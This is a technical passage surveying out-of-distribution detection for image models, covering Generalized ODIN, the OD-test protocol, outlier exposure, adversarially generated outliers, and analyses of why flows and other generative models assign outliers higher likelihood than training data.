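Hsu and colleagues tried to remove the need for outliers altogether. Their detector, Generalized ODIN, keeps the input step but chooses its size from ID validation images alone:

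$$\varepsilon^*=\arg\max_{\varepsilon}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{val}}}S(\tilde{x}_\varepsilon)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_\varepsilon$ is the image after a step of size $\varepsilon$. The search covers only six values, from 0.0025 to 0.08, and uses neither class labels nor FPR95. The rule relies on the observation from ODIN that a step raises the scores of ID images more than those of outliers, so a step that raises ID scores a lot should also widen the gap between the two. But the formula contains no outliers, so it can't detect cases where their scores rise just as much.

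Generalized ODIN also replaces the temperature with a quantity that the network learns. It calculates each logit as a ratio,

$$f_k(x)=\frac{h_k(x)}{g(x)}$$

where $g(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the features. In the main version, $h_k(x)$ is the cosine of the angle between the image's features and a learned vector for class $k$. The detector score is the largest $h_k(x)$.

The design is based on conditional probability. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a class on the assumption that the image is ID, which equals the joint probability of "this class and ID" divided by the probability of "ID". For an outlier, these might both be low, at 0.09 and 0.1, but their ratio is 0.9, so the classifier looks confident. Hsu and colleagues hoped that $h_k$ would learn to behave like the numerator and $g$ like the denominator. They acknowledged that ordinary training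 on ID images does not force this, so the evidence for the design is empirical. Generalized ODIN is not a post-hoc detector, because it requires training a classifier with the new final layer.

The next table gives FPR95 on DenseNets. For ODIN and Mahalanobis, it shows the result with outlier tuning, then the result without it. For the results without outlier tuning, Hsu and colleagues fixed the temperature at 1,000, gave the Mahalanobis layers equal weight and chose the steps by their own rule.

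| ID data | Outliers | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 7.6% → 48.1% | 5.0% → 9.1% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 3.8% → 40.8% | 2.8% → 8.3% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.8% → 51.3% | 9.2% → 9.4% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 57.4% → 40.6% | 13.4% → 18.0% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 58.8% → 36.0% | 8.6% → 17.4% | 6.2% |
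| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 29.4% → 64.7% | 17.5% → 56.7% | 23.0% |

On five of the six dataset pairs, Generalized ODIN beat the detectors that were tuned on the test outliers, so a detector can do well on these benchmarks without that tuning.

The arrows give a rougher measure of how much performance drops without the outliers. Hsu and colleagues copied the tuned figures from Lee and colleagues, who had trained their own networks. The difference in networks may be why ODIN seems to improve without tuning in two rows. The coarse search may also have hurt ODIN on CIFAR-10. Its smallest step was 0.0025, larger than the 0.0014 selected in the original search, assuming the two papers scale pixels the same way.

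Hsu and colleagues compared three versions of $h_k$ and featured the cosine version because it was the most robust in their analysis. That analysis averaged results over the same eight outlier datasets used in their main comparison, so the test outliers still influenced the choice. Choosing among three designs, however, leaks much less information about the test outliers than fitting weights to each pair of datasets.

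The detector's advantage also disappeared when the outliers were new classes in the same style as the training images. DomainNet contains pictures of 345 kinds of object in several styles, including photographs and sketches. Hsu and colleagues trained on photographs of half the classes and used photographs of the other half as outliers. Generalized ODIN's AUROC was 69.8%, compared with 75.1% for MSP and 53.6% for the Mahalanobis detector. When the outliers were instead sketches of the training classes, Generalized ODIN scored 84.5% and MSP 75.5%.

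### Testing on a third dataset

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) describes OD-test, a procedure first posted in 2018 that uses three datasets. The experimenter still tunes the detector on outliers, fitting it to separate an ID dataset from one outlier dataset, but then measures how well it separates new ID images from a different outlier dataset. MSP has only a threshold to fit, while ODIN has a threshold, temperature and step size. The experimenter repeats this for every compatible combination of datasets and averages the results.

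The six ID datasets were MNIST, FashionMNIST, the two CIFAR datasets, TinyImageNet and STL-10. Image size ranged from 784 values for MNIST's digits to 27,648 for STL-10's photographs. Printed letters and two kinds of random noise served as additional outliers. Each test used equal numbers of ID images and outliers and measured accuracy, so guessing gives 50%. Shafaei and colleagues ran 34 detector variants on 308 triplets of datasets, in more than 10,000 experiments. For comparison, they ran 22 variants on the usual kind of test, with 46 dataset pairs.

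The detectors included:

- MSP, ODIN and simple classifiers fitted to the logits;
- the distance from an image to its nearest training images;
- the error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it;
- MC-Dropout, which averages several predictions from one network with random parts switched off;
- a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of five networks;
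- PixelCNN++, a generative model that supplies a likelihood;
- OpenMax, which adds a probability for "unknown" to the classifier's output.

An ordinary network, trained as a control to separate the ID dataset from the outlier dataset, was almost perfect on dataset pairs, but its accuracy fell to 68% on a third dataset. It had learned the difference between two particular datasets, which often didn't apply to another. More generally, performance tended to fall most for the detectors with the most freedom to adapt to the tuning outliers. A fitted combination of layer scores has more of that freedom than a single threshold.

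ODIN was the best detector on the higher-resolution datasets, but its average accuracy was below 80%, and the detectors' averages on these images were mostly between 60% and 78%. Cruder methods were enough on the simplest datasets, so good results on MNIST alone were weak evidence for a sophisticated detector. The autoencoder's error detected outliers almost perfectly on MNIST. The distance to the nearest training images matched or beat the other methods on low-dimensional data, but fell towards chance on larger images. Averaged over all datasets, the distance to the single nearest training image beat MSP and the deep ensemble.

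The variety of the ID data seems to matter at least as much as image resolution, which doesn't explain the whole decline. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same image size and number of images, yet most detectors were much less accurate with CIFAR-100 as ID data. The nearest-neighbour detector also did better on STL-10 than on TinyImageNet, although STL-10 images are larger. A better classifier didn't guarantee a better detector. MSP and ODIN both worked better on average with a VGG network than with a ResNet, even though ResNets generally classify images more accurately.

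OD-test accuracies are not directly comparable with AUROC, because accuracy also depends on whether the threshold chosen on the tuning outliers works for new ones. Suppose all ID images score 0.9, the tuning outliers score 0.2 and the outliers in the third dataset score 0.7. A threshold of 0.55 separates the tuning data perfectly, but every outlier in the third dataset scores above it and is accepted as ID. Accuracy is 50%, while AUROC is 100% because every ID image still scores higher than every outlier. Some of the drop in OD-test may come from misplaced thresholds, which a user could avoid by setting the threshold from ID images alone, as FPR95 does.

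The test partly supports ODIN, which outperformed the other detectors on the harder images even when its settings were chosen with different outliers from those used for testing. But its accuracy was below 80%, far from the near-perfect separation on the original pairs, and Shafaei and colleagues concluded that none of the detectors was ready for high-dimensional images without further work.

### Outlier exposure

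Outliers can also enter through the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues did this openly with outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain on a large auxiliary set of outliers. The training loss adds a second term to the usual one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k\mid x')\Big]$$

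The first term is small when the network labels ID images correctly. The second is smallest when the network gives all $K$ classes the same probability on an auxiliary image. With three classes, probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 make this second term 2.85, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 make it 1.12, close to the minimum of 1.10. After training, the detector is MSP.

Hendrycks and colleagues criticised earlier detectors for fitting their parameters to each source of test outliers. To avoid this, they set the weight $\beta$ to 0.5 for all image experiments, using separate validation outliers, and tested on datasets that the network hadn't seen. For the CIFAR and SVHN classifiers, the auxiliary set was 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, from which they removed every image that also appears in CIFAR. For TinyImageNet and Places365, a set of scene photographs,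 they used the larger ImageNet collection of about 22,000 classes, with the standard 1,000 classes removed.

Average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10, from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100 and from 64.9% to 92.2% for TinyImageNet. Text classifiers also improved. With Wikipedia sentences as the auxiliary set, AUROC for a movie review classifier rose from 61.6% to 89.3%.

Some of this was real generalisation. The SVHN classifier trained with outlier exposure could detect emojis and photographed letters, although its auxiliary images were natural pictures. The choice of auxiliary data still mattered. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as auxiliary outliers, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new outliers.

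Even without duplicate images, the auxiliary set is still related to the test. CIFAR's pictures came from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the rest of that collection probably contains many pictures of the same kinds of object, at the same size and from the same sources. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that the choice of collection mattered. Because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn it over ethical concerns, Yoon and colleagues tried training such detectors on other datasets, but could not match the original performance.

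Li and colleagues tested the dependence on similarity more directly, using a related method that adds an "outlier" class to the classifier. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and used pictures of cups and skyscrapers for the outlier class. The network recognised bottles and cans as outliers, because they resemble cups, but failed to recognise hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

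They also tried outlier exposure itself on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using TIN-597, a set of small natural photographs, as the auxiliary data. Detection improved on most of the six outlier datasets, but not on MNIST, whose greyscale digits look nothing like the auxiliary photographs.

Outlier exposure also made the network worse at classifying familiar objects. Li and colleagues tested the network under covariate shift, using two datasets of similar objects from other sources and a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 types of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression. Accuracy fell by over 10% across these datasets, and noticeably on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A likely reason is that a network trained to be unsure about a wide range of pictures also becomes unsure about unusual pictures of its own classes.

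Hendrycks and colleagues chose $\beta$ so that accuracy on ordinary ID images barely changed. They mostly fine-tuned already trained networks for 10 epochs, while Li and colleagues trained for 100, so the size of the side effect probably depends on the training recipe. It still matters for safety, because a camera system that gets better at noticing unknown objects may get worse at recognising known ones in fog.

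### Generating harder outliers

OD-test tunes detectors on one outlier dataset and tests them on another. Several detectors had reached an AUROC above 99% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so the ordinary test could no longer distinguish between them. Yoon and colleagues instead searched for variations of the images in each test dataset that fool the detector.

Their method starts with a generator $g$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. They used three kinds. An affine generator rotates, shifts, scales and shears a real outlier, and a colour generator changes its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. A generative adversarial network (GAN), trained on the outlier dataset, produces new house numbers or faces. The images should still be outliers, since a tilted or pink house number is not one of CIFAR-10's animals or vehicles.

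If $u(x)$ is a score that is high for unfamiliar images, they sampled $z$ with probability proportional to

$$e^{-u(g(z))/\tau}$$

so that images which the detector finds familiar come up more often. The search makes small random changes to $z$. It keeps every change that makes the image look more familiar to the detector and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, which helps it escape dead ends. After 2,000 steps, it returns the most familiar-looking image it found. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as ID data, for three of the detectors.

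| Detector | SVHN, original | SVHN, affine | SVHN, colour | SVHN, GAN | CelebA, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.3% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% | 79.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% | 99.2% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% | 89.0% |

CSI uses features that a network learned without labels, partly by comparing altered copies of images. On the original house numbers, the three detectors were within half a percentage point of each other. On the hardest colour variations, the Mahalanobis detector did slightly worse than guessing, and it was especially likely to accept pink and cyan images. The GAN also produced a house number that this detector scored as more familiar than all but two of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

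Yoon and colleagues followed the original procedure and fitted the Mahalanobis layer weights on 1,000 SVHN images, while noting that using test outliers this way is usually unacceptable. Performance fell from 99.3% on SVHN to 79.6% on unaltered CelebA faces, as one would expect from leakage. This doesn't prove leakage, because they did not refit the weights on faces, and CSI also did worse on CelebA without any such tuning.

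These are worst-case results, so the AUROC of 48.4% doesn't mean that the detector would miss half of the discoloured house numbers in normal use. The GAN sometimes produced noise instead of realistic pictures, and Yoon and colleagues kept those images in the results. A detector can also have an advantage if its training resembles the test. Yoon and colleagues suggest that CSI resisted the affine and colour changes because it had trained with similar ones. Someone still has to choose the starting datasets, so a detector that withstood every variation of house numbers and faces could still fail on something else.

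## Why generative models can assign outliers higher likelihood than training data

Most of the detectors described so far start from a classifier. An older approach models the inputs without using class labels. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop proposed estimating the probability density $p(x)$ of the training data and rejecting any input whose density falls below a threshold. A classifier was trained on few examples in regions of low density, so its answers there deserve little trust. A designer might choose a threshold that accepts 95% of inputs from the training distribution.

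Detecting outliers by their low likelihood under a generative model needs no outliers for tuning, so it would avoid the leakage that helped ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. It also seemed promising because a density must integrate to one over all possible images, so raising it for some images means lowering it for others. If training raises the density of images of animals and vehicles, it ought to lower the density of images of house numbers.

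### Three kinds of generative model

A normalizing flow is a neural network $F$ that turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z=F(x)$ of the same length, and that can also run backwards to recover the image exactly. The designer picks a simple density $p_Z$ for $z$, usually a standard Gaussian. The image's density then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z\big(F(x)\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\right|$$

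The last term, the volume term, measures how much $F$ stretches the space around $x$. For example, if $F(x)=2x$ in one dimension, the input 0.5 maps to 1, where a standard Gaussian has density 0.242. Because $F$ doubles all distances, the density at 0.5 is twice that, or 0.484. Training adjusts $F$ to maximize the average of $\log p(x)$ over the training images.

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones and multiplies the probabilities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short random code, reconstructs the image from it, and gives an approximate likelihood.

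Researchers usually report these likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image. Lower figures mean higher likelihood. The figure is roughly the number of bits per value a compression program based on the model would need, compared with 8 bits for an uncompressed colour value.

### The reversal

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea with Glow, a leading flow model at the time. They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN outliers, then did the same with FashionMNIST and MNIST. The table gives average bits per dimension.

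| Input | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| ID test images | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Outliers | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |
| One constant colour | 0.589 | 0.339 |

Both models gave the outliers higher likelihood than their own training images. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the gap is 1.075 bits per dimension. A CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, which makes the density about $2^{3300}$ times higher. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, with 784 values per image, the gap is about 880 bits. In both cases the whole histogram of outlier likelihoods shifted upwards, so a few odd images could not have caused the gap.

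Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained Glow on CelebA and tested it on SVHN. A Glow trained on ImageNet assigned higher likelihood to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet, though the difference was modest for the two CIFAR datasets. PixelCNNs and VAEs also assigned higher likelihood to SVHN when trained on CIFAR-10, and to MNIST when trained on FashionMNIST.

Other groups found the problem at about the same time. Choi and Jang independently reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN reversal for Glow. Shafaei and colleagues found that PixelCNN++ was an unreliable detector, as did Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich in their work on outlier exposure.

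Whether outliers get higher likelihood than training data depends on which dataset in a pair the model is trained on. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) used likelihood as the detector score and measured AUROC for Glow and for RealNVP, an earlier flow. NotMNIST contains printed letters in the same format as MNIST.

| Training data | Outliers | RealNVP | Glow |
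|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0% | 5.5% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0% | 52.9% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 10.8% | 13.3% |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 99.99% | 99.96% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 72.1% | 80.2% |

An AUROC of 5.5% means the ranking is almost perfectly backwards. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to 94.5%, but it would also cut Glow's 99.1% on the opposite pair to 0.9% and rank random noise as more familiar than anything else in the first table.

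The choice of outliers can hide the problem. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports how well the likelihood of a VAE trained on FashionMNIST detects outliers. AUROC was 99.8% with SVHN as outliers and 100% with CIFAR-10, but 63.0% with KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, and 16.5% with MNIST. Tests on only SVHN and CIFAR-10, the two colour datasets, would have made the detector look nearly perfect.

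### Checks on simple causes

Nalisnick and colleagues tried to close the likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN by averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models trained from different starting points, but the gap barely changed. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout.

They then looked at the two terms in the change-of-variables formula separately. SVHN images had slightly lower density than CIFAR-10 images under the Gaussian, as one would hope, but their volume term was much higher. This suggested that the volume term caused SVHN's higher likelihood. To test this, they built a constant-volume Glow, whose volume term is the same for every image, and it still assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10.

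### Smaller variance, higher likelihood

The constant-volume model is simple enough to analyse. Write $p^*$ for the training distribution and $q$ for the outlier distribution, and assume that both have the same mean image $x_0$. Near $x_0$, a second-order expansion gives

$$\log p(x)\approx\log p(x_0)+g^{\top}(x-x_0)+\tfrac12(x-x_0)^{\top}H(x-x_0)$$

where $g$ and $H$ contain the first and second derivatives of $\log p$ at $x_0$. Now average this over $q$, average it over $p^*$, and subtract. The constant cancels, and the linear term vanishes because both averages of $x-x_0$ are zero. With $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ for the two covariance matrices, what remains is

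$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\big\{H(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

The log density curves downwards around a peak, so $H$ is negative. If the outliers also vary less than the training data, the product is positive and the outliers have higher likelihood on average, because they stay closer to the peak.

For the constant-volume Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues reduced this to one term per colour channel. Each term contains a squared factor $\alpha_c^2$, which comes from the network's weights, and the difference in variance between the datasets, summed over the 1,024 pixel positions. For the three channels, these summed variances are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in SVHN, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 in CIFAR-10. Write $v_c$ for SVHN's variance in channel $c$, $w_c$ for CIFAR-10's, and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the Gaussian. The difference in average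 log-likelihood is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\alpha_c^2\,(w_c-v_c)$$

$$=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big[12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\Big]\ge 0$$

The sign of the estimated likelihood difference doesn't depend on the model's weights, which is consistent with the failure of both the ensemble and early stopping to fix the problem. Swapping the datasets reverses the sign, which is consistent with the asymmetry between them. ImageNet has the highest variance of the colour datasets Nalisnick and colleagues compared, and a model trained on it does give the CIFAR datasets and SVHN higher likelihood. When they reduced the variance of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by pulling pixel values towards mid-grey, the likelihood of both rose. They concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

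The derivation relies on several strong assumptions. It treats the means as equal, although some differ by up to 38 levels on the 256-level colour scale. It keeps only second-order terms and ignores how the flow's translation networks respond to their inputs. It also treats the covariance matrices as diagonal, as if neighbouring pixels varied independently, which is far from true of photographs.

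The last assumption can change the answer. Consider images with two pixels, each with variance 1 in the training data and with a correlation of 0.99. The outliers' pixels have variance 0.5 and no correlation. For a Gaussian model fitted to the training data, the diagonal calculation predicts that outliers gain 0.5 nats on average (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The exact calculation is

$$\tfrac12\big(2-\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_{p^*}^{-1}\Sigma_q)\big)=\tfrac12\left(2-\frac{0.5}{1.99}-\frac{0.5}{0.01}\right)\approx-24$$

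The outliers vary less in each pixel but far more in the difference between the two pixels, which lowers their log-likelihood by 24 nats. The Mahalanobis detector used the same kind of signal to detect images of house numbers, relying on directions in which the training features hardly vary.

Low variance in individual pixels does not force every model to assign SVHN higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (Just and Ghosal, 2019) illustrates this objection with a sphere inside a ring. The two shapes don't overlap, even though they can have the same centre and the sphere can have less variance along every axis. The paper also fits a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to CIFAR-10. Its average log-likelihood was about 5,060 for CIFAR-10 test images and −199,300 for SVHN, and AUROC was 100%.

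### Simplicity and mismatch

Another way to break down the likelihood needs no approximation. For any outlier distribution $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)]=-\mathbb{H}(q)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy $\mathbb{H}(q)$ is the average code length for the outliers under a perfect model of them, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is the extra length from using the model $p$ instead. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) uses this split to argue that simple datasets can get high likelihood even when they match the model poorly.

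Nalisnick and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of both parts. A Glow model trained on SVHN used 2.057 bits per dimension to encode SVHN test images, while one trained on CIFAR-10 used 2.389. Using the wrong model therefore adds about 1,020 bits per image. But SVHN images are so simple that they take about 4,320 fewer bits than CIFAR-10 images when each dataset has its own model. Subtracting 1,020 from 4,320 gives the observed gap of 3,300 bits.

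The CIFAR-10 model's likelihoods contain strong evidence that house-number images are out of distribution, but differences in image simplicity have a larger effect on the likelihood. Corrected likelihood scores are designed to remove that effect. The calculation doesn't settle whether a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would also assign higher likelihood to house numbers, and most of the competing explanations differ on this point.

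### The typical set

The point with the highest density need not look like a sample. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the origin and falls steadily with distance, but the volume of a thin shell at radius $r$ grows in proportion to $r^{3071}$. The two effects balance near $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$, and almost every sample lies between 53 and 58 from the origin. The density at the origin is about $2^{2200}$ times higher than at radius 55, yet in practice no sample comes close to the origin.

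Information theorists call the region where samples do fall the typical set. For a single image, it consists of the points where $-\log p(x)$ is close to its average, the entropy:

$$\big|-\log p(x)-\mathbb{H}(p)\big|\le\epsilon$$

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues suggested in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) that, for a model trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN images lie in a high-density region outside the typical set. This would explain why the model never generates anything that looks like a house number. Similarly, an all-black image had the highest density of any input they tested on a FashionMNIST model, but the model never generated one.

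The suggestion leads to a two-sided test, which rejects inputs whose likelihood is either too low or too high. Nalisnick and colleagues applied it to the average likelihood of a small batch of images, because the likelihoods of single images vary a lot. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image SVHN batches, while wrongly flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

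The test failed when the model assigned similar likelihoods to both datasets. A Glow model trained on CelebA gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same range of likelihoods as faces. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST likewise gave NotMNIST images almost the same range as its training data, and the test flagged only 1% of NotMNIST batches, even with 25 images in each. With a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged 99% of NotMNIST batches with just two images in each, so the result depends on the model as well as the datasets.

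This explanation has two versions that are easy to confuse. In the first, house numbers lie outside the trained model's typical set, which describes what happened and is compatible with a badly fitted model. In the second, house numbers have high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, so even a perfect model would assign them higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) also argues that an input's membership of the typical set matters more than its likelihood.

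### What flows learn about pixels

Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside the flows. RealNVP and Glow consist mainly of coupling layers, which split the pixel values into two groups $A$ and $B$. A layer leaves $A$ unchanged and uses it to compute a shift $t$ and a scale $s$ for $B$:

$$y_B=\big(x_B+t(x_A)\big)\,e^{s(x_A)}$$

The layer's volume term is the sum of the scales, so large scales increase it. But they also magnify the prediction error, $x_B + t(x_A)$, and large outputs have low density under the Gaussian. Large scales therefore raise the likelihood overall only if $-t(x_A)$ predicts $x_B$ accurately. For one dimension with $s=4$, the volume term adds 4 nats and the error is multiplied by about 55. An error of 0.01 then lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.15 nats, leaving a net gain of 3.85, while an error of 0.2 lowers it by about 60 nats.

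The standard design splits the pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so a layer can predict each hidden pixel from its neighbours. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any photograph or drawing. A small RealNVP trained only on images of clothing could therefore fill in the hidden pixels of handwritten digits, and its scales were especially large in patches of one colour. Images of house numbers and digits have many such patches, which would explain why they receive such high likelihoods.

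Kirichenko and colleagues also found a less obvious shortcut. They changed the split so that each layer had to predict one half of the image from the other. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the later layers reproduced their hidden halves almost perfectly, even for digits that the model had never seen. No model could infer the top of an unfamiliar digit so accurately from its bottom alone. The first layer had encoded information about the top half into the bottom half, and the next layer used it.

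To test this account, they made both shortcuts harder to use. They forced the shift and scale networks to pass their information through a narrow layer of 10, 50 or 100 numbers. At every width, the RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST gave clothing higher likelihood than MNIST digits. Narrow layers also reduced the problem for a model trained on CelebA faces, but SVHN house numbers still had slightly higher likelihood. A split that delayed the hidden information over several layers gave clothing higher likelihood than digits on average and brought the likelihood of faces close to that of house numbers.

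The ranking changed in these experiments while the datasets stayed the same, so the reversal can't be due to the data alone. It isn't due to limited model capacity either. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA, it separated the two easily. But SVHN, which wasn't used in training, still had about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

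High dimensionality doesn't fully explain why flows assign outliers higher likelihood. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP flow on 1,792 features per image from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The AUROC rose from 6% to 73% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 6% to 99.99% for CelebA against SVHN. The number of dimensions fell by less than half. The larger change was that the features described objects instead of pixels, although the classifier learned them from labelled data that the original flow never had.

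### Other architectures and priors

Just and Ghosal tried masked autoregressive flows, which use fully connected networks instead of convolutions and so have no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, two such flows reached an AUROC of 100%. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, a better fit to the ID data did not guarantee better detection. A small flow reached 91.8%, but a larger one reached only 73.5%, even though it gave FashionMNIST test images much higher likelihood than the small one did. A third design, with 44 million parameters, scored 50%.

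The prior, the simple density that the designer chooses for $z$, also matters. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) pointed out in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* that real datasets often consist of separate clusters, such as trousers and sneakers, while a standard Gaussian has only one. A smooth invertible network can't fully split one cluster into two, so it leaves a region of fairly high density between them. The second-order argument has a related weakness, because it effectively treats the training data as one broad Gaussian, and images near the centre of that Gaussian may look nothing like any of the clusters.

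In a two-dimensional test with two clusters, a flow with a standard Gaussian prior assigned an average log-likelihood of −3.25 to in-distribution points and −4.87 to outliers between the clusters. With a two-part prior, the outliers' average fell to −40.11. Kamoi and Kobayashi then trained models on only the trousers and sneakers from FashionMNIST. The two-part prior lowered the average log-likelihood of MNIST images from −1,372 to −2,680 under Glow and from −1,648 to −2,822 under the VAE.

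The training images were assigned to parts of the prior by hand or by clustering, using small subsets because the full datasets would need many parts. Clusters in the training data can't fully explain why outliers get higher likelihood, because models trained only on trousers or only on sneakers, with an ordinary prior, still showed this reversal.

### Estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the models misestimate the density of house-number images. No one would expect to draw such an image from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with unlimited samples, so its true density there should be zero. A perfect model would then separate the two datasets completely. In the entropy formula, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ would be infinite, and the low entropy of the house-number images could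 not offset it.

A model can have good held-out likelihood and still assign outliers higher likelihood than its training data, because a tiny error in the density is enough. For example, suppose a model mixes a perfect density for CIFAR-10, with a weight of 0.999, and a perfect density for SVHN, with a weight of 0.001. Adding the SVHN density lowers the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images by at most 0.0015 bits per image, which is too little to detect in an experiment. An SVHN image takes only about 10 bits more to encode than under the SVHN density alone, so it keeps nearly all of its advantage of more than 4,000 bits over CIFAR-10 images. Even if the SVHN weight were one in a billion, the difference would be only 30 bits, and the model would generate a house number about once in a billion samples.

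*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) had already argued that researchers should expect this kind of failure. They choose models by their likelihood on held-out ID images, which doesn't measure the density a model assigns elsewhere. They also don't know the entropy of the true distribution, so they can't tell how far the best available model is from a perfect one.

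Zhang and colleagues also object to the claim that house numbers have high density under the true distribution. The two distributions would then overlap, so no detector could separate them perfectly, and a wrong model could beat a perfect one at detecting outliers. Suppose ID images are plain 60% of the time and detailed 40% of the time, while outliers are plain 90% of the time and detailed 10%. A perfect model of the ID data gives plain images the higher probability, and its AUROC is 35%. A model that wrongly gives detailed images the higher probability gets 65%. Zhang and colleagues find these consequences implausible, but the consequences are not contradictions, and real anomalies may well overlap with normal data.

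They also show, more generally, that no detector score beats chance against every possible outlier distribution. For almost any score, one can group ID images with equal scores and build a new distribution that produces only some images from each group but has the same distribution of scores as the ID data. AUROC is then 50%. The constructed outliers are possible ID images, so they are an odd target for a detector, but the result means that any claim about detection needs an assumption about which outliers matter.

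The pixel-correlation account fits well with the estimation-error explanation because it describes where the misplaced density comes from. A flow that relies on neighbouring pixels assigns higher density to smooth images in general, and ordinary training never includes the images of house numbers that would reveal the error.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) are more pessimistic in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. A density measures probability per unit of volume, so it changes when the same objects are described in different units. For example, if a pixel's brightness $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its density is 1 throughout. If a camera stores $v=\sqrt{u}$ instead, the density becomes $2v$. A dark pixel with $u=0.01$ then has density 0.2 and a bright one with $u=0.81$ has density 1.8, although neither has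 become any rarer.

Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable invertible change of coordinates can make the density constant everywhere, or rank the points by density in almost any order. The change loses no information, but a threshold on density now accepts and rejects different objects. The two-sided typicality test has the same weakness.

One visual example is an image of nearly black pixels in which about one pixel in a thousand is white and one in ten thousand is dark grey. The white pixels stand out to the eye. But the black shades are spread over a volume of colour space a thousand times larger than the white ones, so white and black have equal density, and even a perfect model flags only the grey pixels. Because the grey pixels are the rarest, the example shows a conflict with human intuition more than a failure to find rare events.

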